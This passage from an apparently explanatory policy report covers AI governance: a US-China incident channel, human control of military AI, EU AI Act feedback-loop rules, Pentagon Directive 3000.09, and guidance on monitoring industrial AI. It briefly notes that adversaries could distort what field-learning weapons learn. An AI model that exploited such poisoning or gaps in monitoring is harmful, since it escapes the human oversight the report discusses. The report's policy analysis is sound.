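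Neither government has published enough detail to show whether the channel could do that. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end of the channel. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. There appears to be no public report that the channel has begun to operate.

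Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

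Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A runaway exchange could start with actions well below that level, such as a radar alert, a jammed signal or a single drone. By the time a person had to approve a major operation, the software might already have produced what looked like evidence for it.

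UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that, in a separate effort, defence officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China suspended an earlier military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but contacts remained limited. A government that cuts off contact to show anger is likely to close such a channel during a crisis, when it is most needed.

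The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, favours regular contact for a related reason. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Frequent routine messages would also help each side's officials learn how the other describes an accident.

### European law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

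These duties do not apply yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including several in policing and infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15(4) would not apply to a European equivalent of Lavender or Maven.

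The article would most clearly cover a learning system that scores people, such as a European version of Chicago's heat list. Its developer would have to deal with any loop between arrests and scores. The article may not cover the usual patrol loop, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly covers software that assesses people. A program that only ranks city blocks seems to fall outside that list.

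The Act's article on feedback loops also leaves a gap because it applies only to systems that "continue to learn". In the load-shedding example, the growing outages could happen even if the model learned nothing after installation. The article would not cover that case, but the Act's general duty to manage risks might, since safety components in the electricity supply are on the high-risk list. Hidden loops between two companies' systems would be difficult to catch under either rule, because neither developer can see the whole loop.

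Since February 2025, a separate rule, Article 5, has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not ban software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban could prevent some loops by keeping the banned software from affecting its own data. But it does not cover forecasts about places, and a developer could argue that a score partly based on past arrests does not rely solely on profiling.

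### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

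That phrase has no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A drone can also move between categories without hardware changes. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator has had to approve each attack. A commander who dropped that requirement in wartime could quickly raise the gain of a feedback loop.

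The directive's more specific parts require realistic training on a system's limits, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and testing of hardware and software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These rules address the failures behind the Patriot accidents of 2003 better than they address a flash war, because even a thorough test of the Pentagon's own weapon cannot include the opponent's secret software.

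Software that recommends targets also fits the directive poorly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system. Under the existing definitions, each missile counts as an ordinary weapon that a person fired, even though Maven can influence hundreds of strikes a day.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the January 2023 version remains the safest guide to the rules.

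Testing before use also reveals less about a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an opponent can influence what such a weapon learns by distorting what it observes. The recent drone attacks it describes did not involve this kind of learning. If armies adopt such weapons, they will have to monitor them after deployment as well as test them beforehand.

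The Pentagon already encourages monitoring in a 2021 memo on responsible AI, but the memo lacks the force of a directive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored in use. Four said their requirements did not match the memo's principles. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the memo's principles had also filled only three of its ten positions by February.

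International rules are less developed. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that in September 2026 governments agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that a review conference in Geneva was due to consider the next steps in November. It also describes a July attack in which a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Investigators reportedly found that operators directed the drone towards the station and software then chose the exact target. A rule that requires only human involvement would not necessarily have prevented this attack.

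### Guidance for industrial control

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and water plants. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, monitor the AI after installation, and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails.

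An electricity company that followed this advice would have a good chance of catching the load-shedding loop if someone compared each forecast with the power homes drew after reconnection. The advice on fallbacks would also help with the faulty battery controller. But the guidance is voluntary, and it applies only where a company has chosen to use AI.

It would not have caught the shared settings that made data centres in Virginia leave the grid together, because those settings followed a simple counting rule. It also would not have stopped the timing fault at Amazon or the flood of connection attempts on the air traffic network. NERC is writing binding standards for large computing loads, which deal with the Virginia problem more directly because they apply based on a site's power use and grid connection, whether or not it runs AI.
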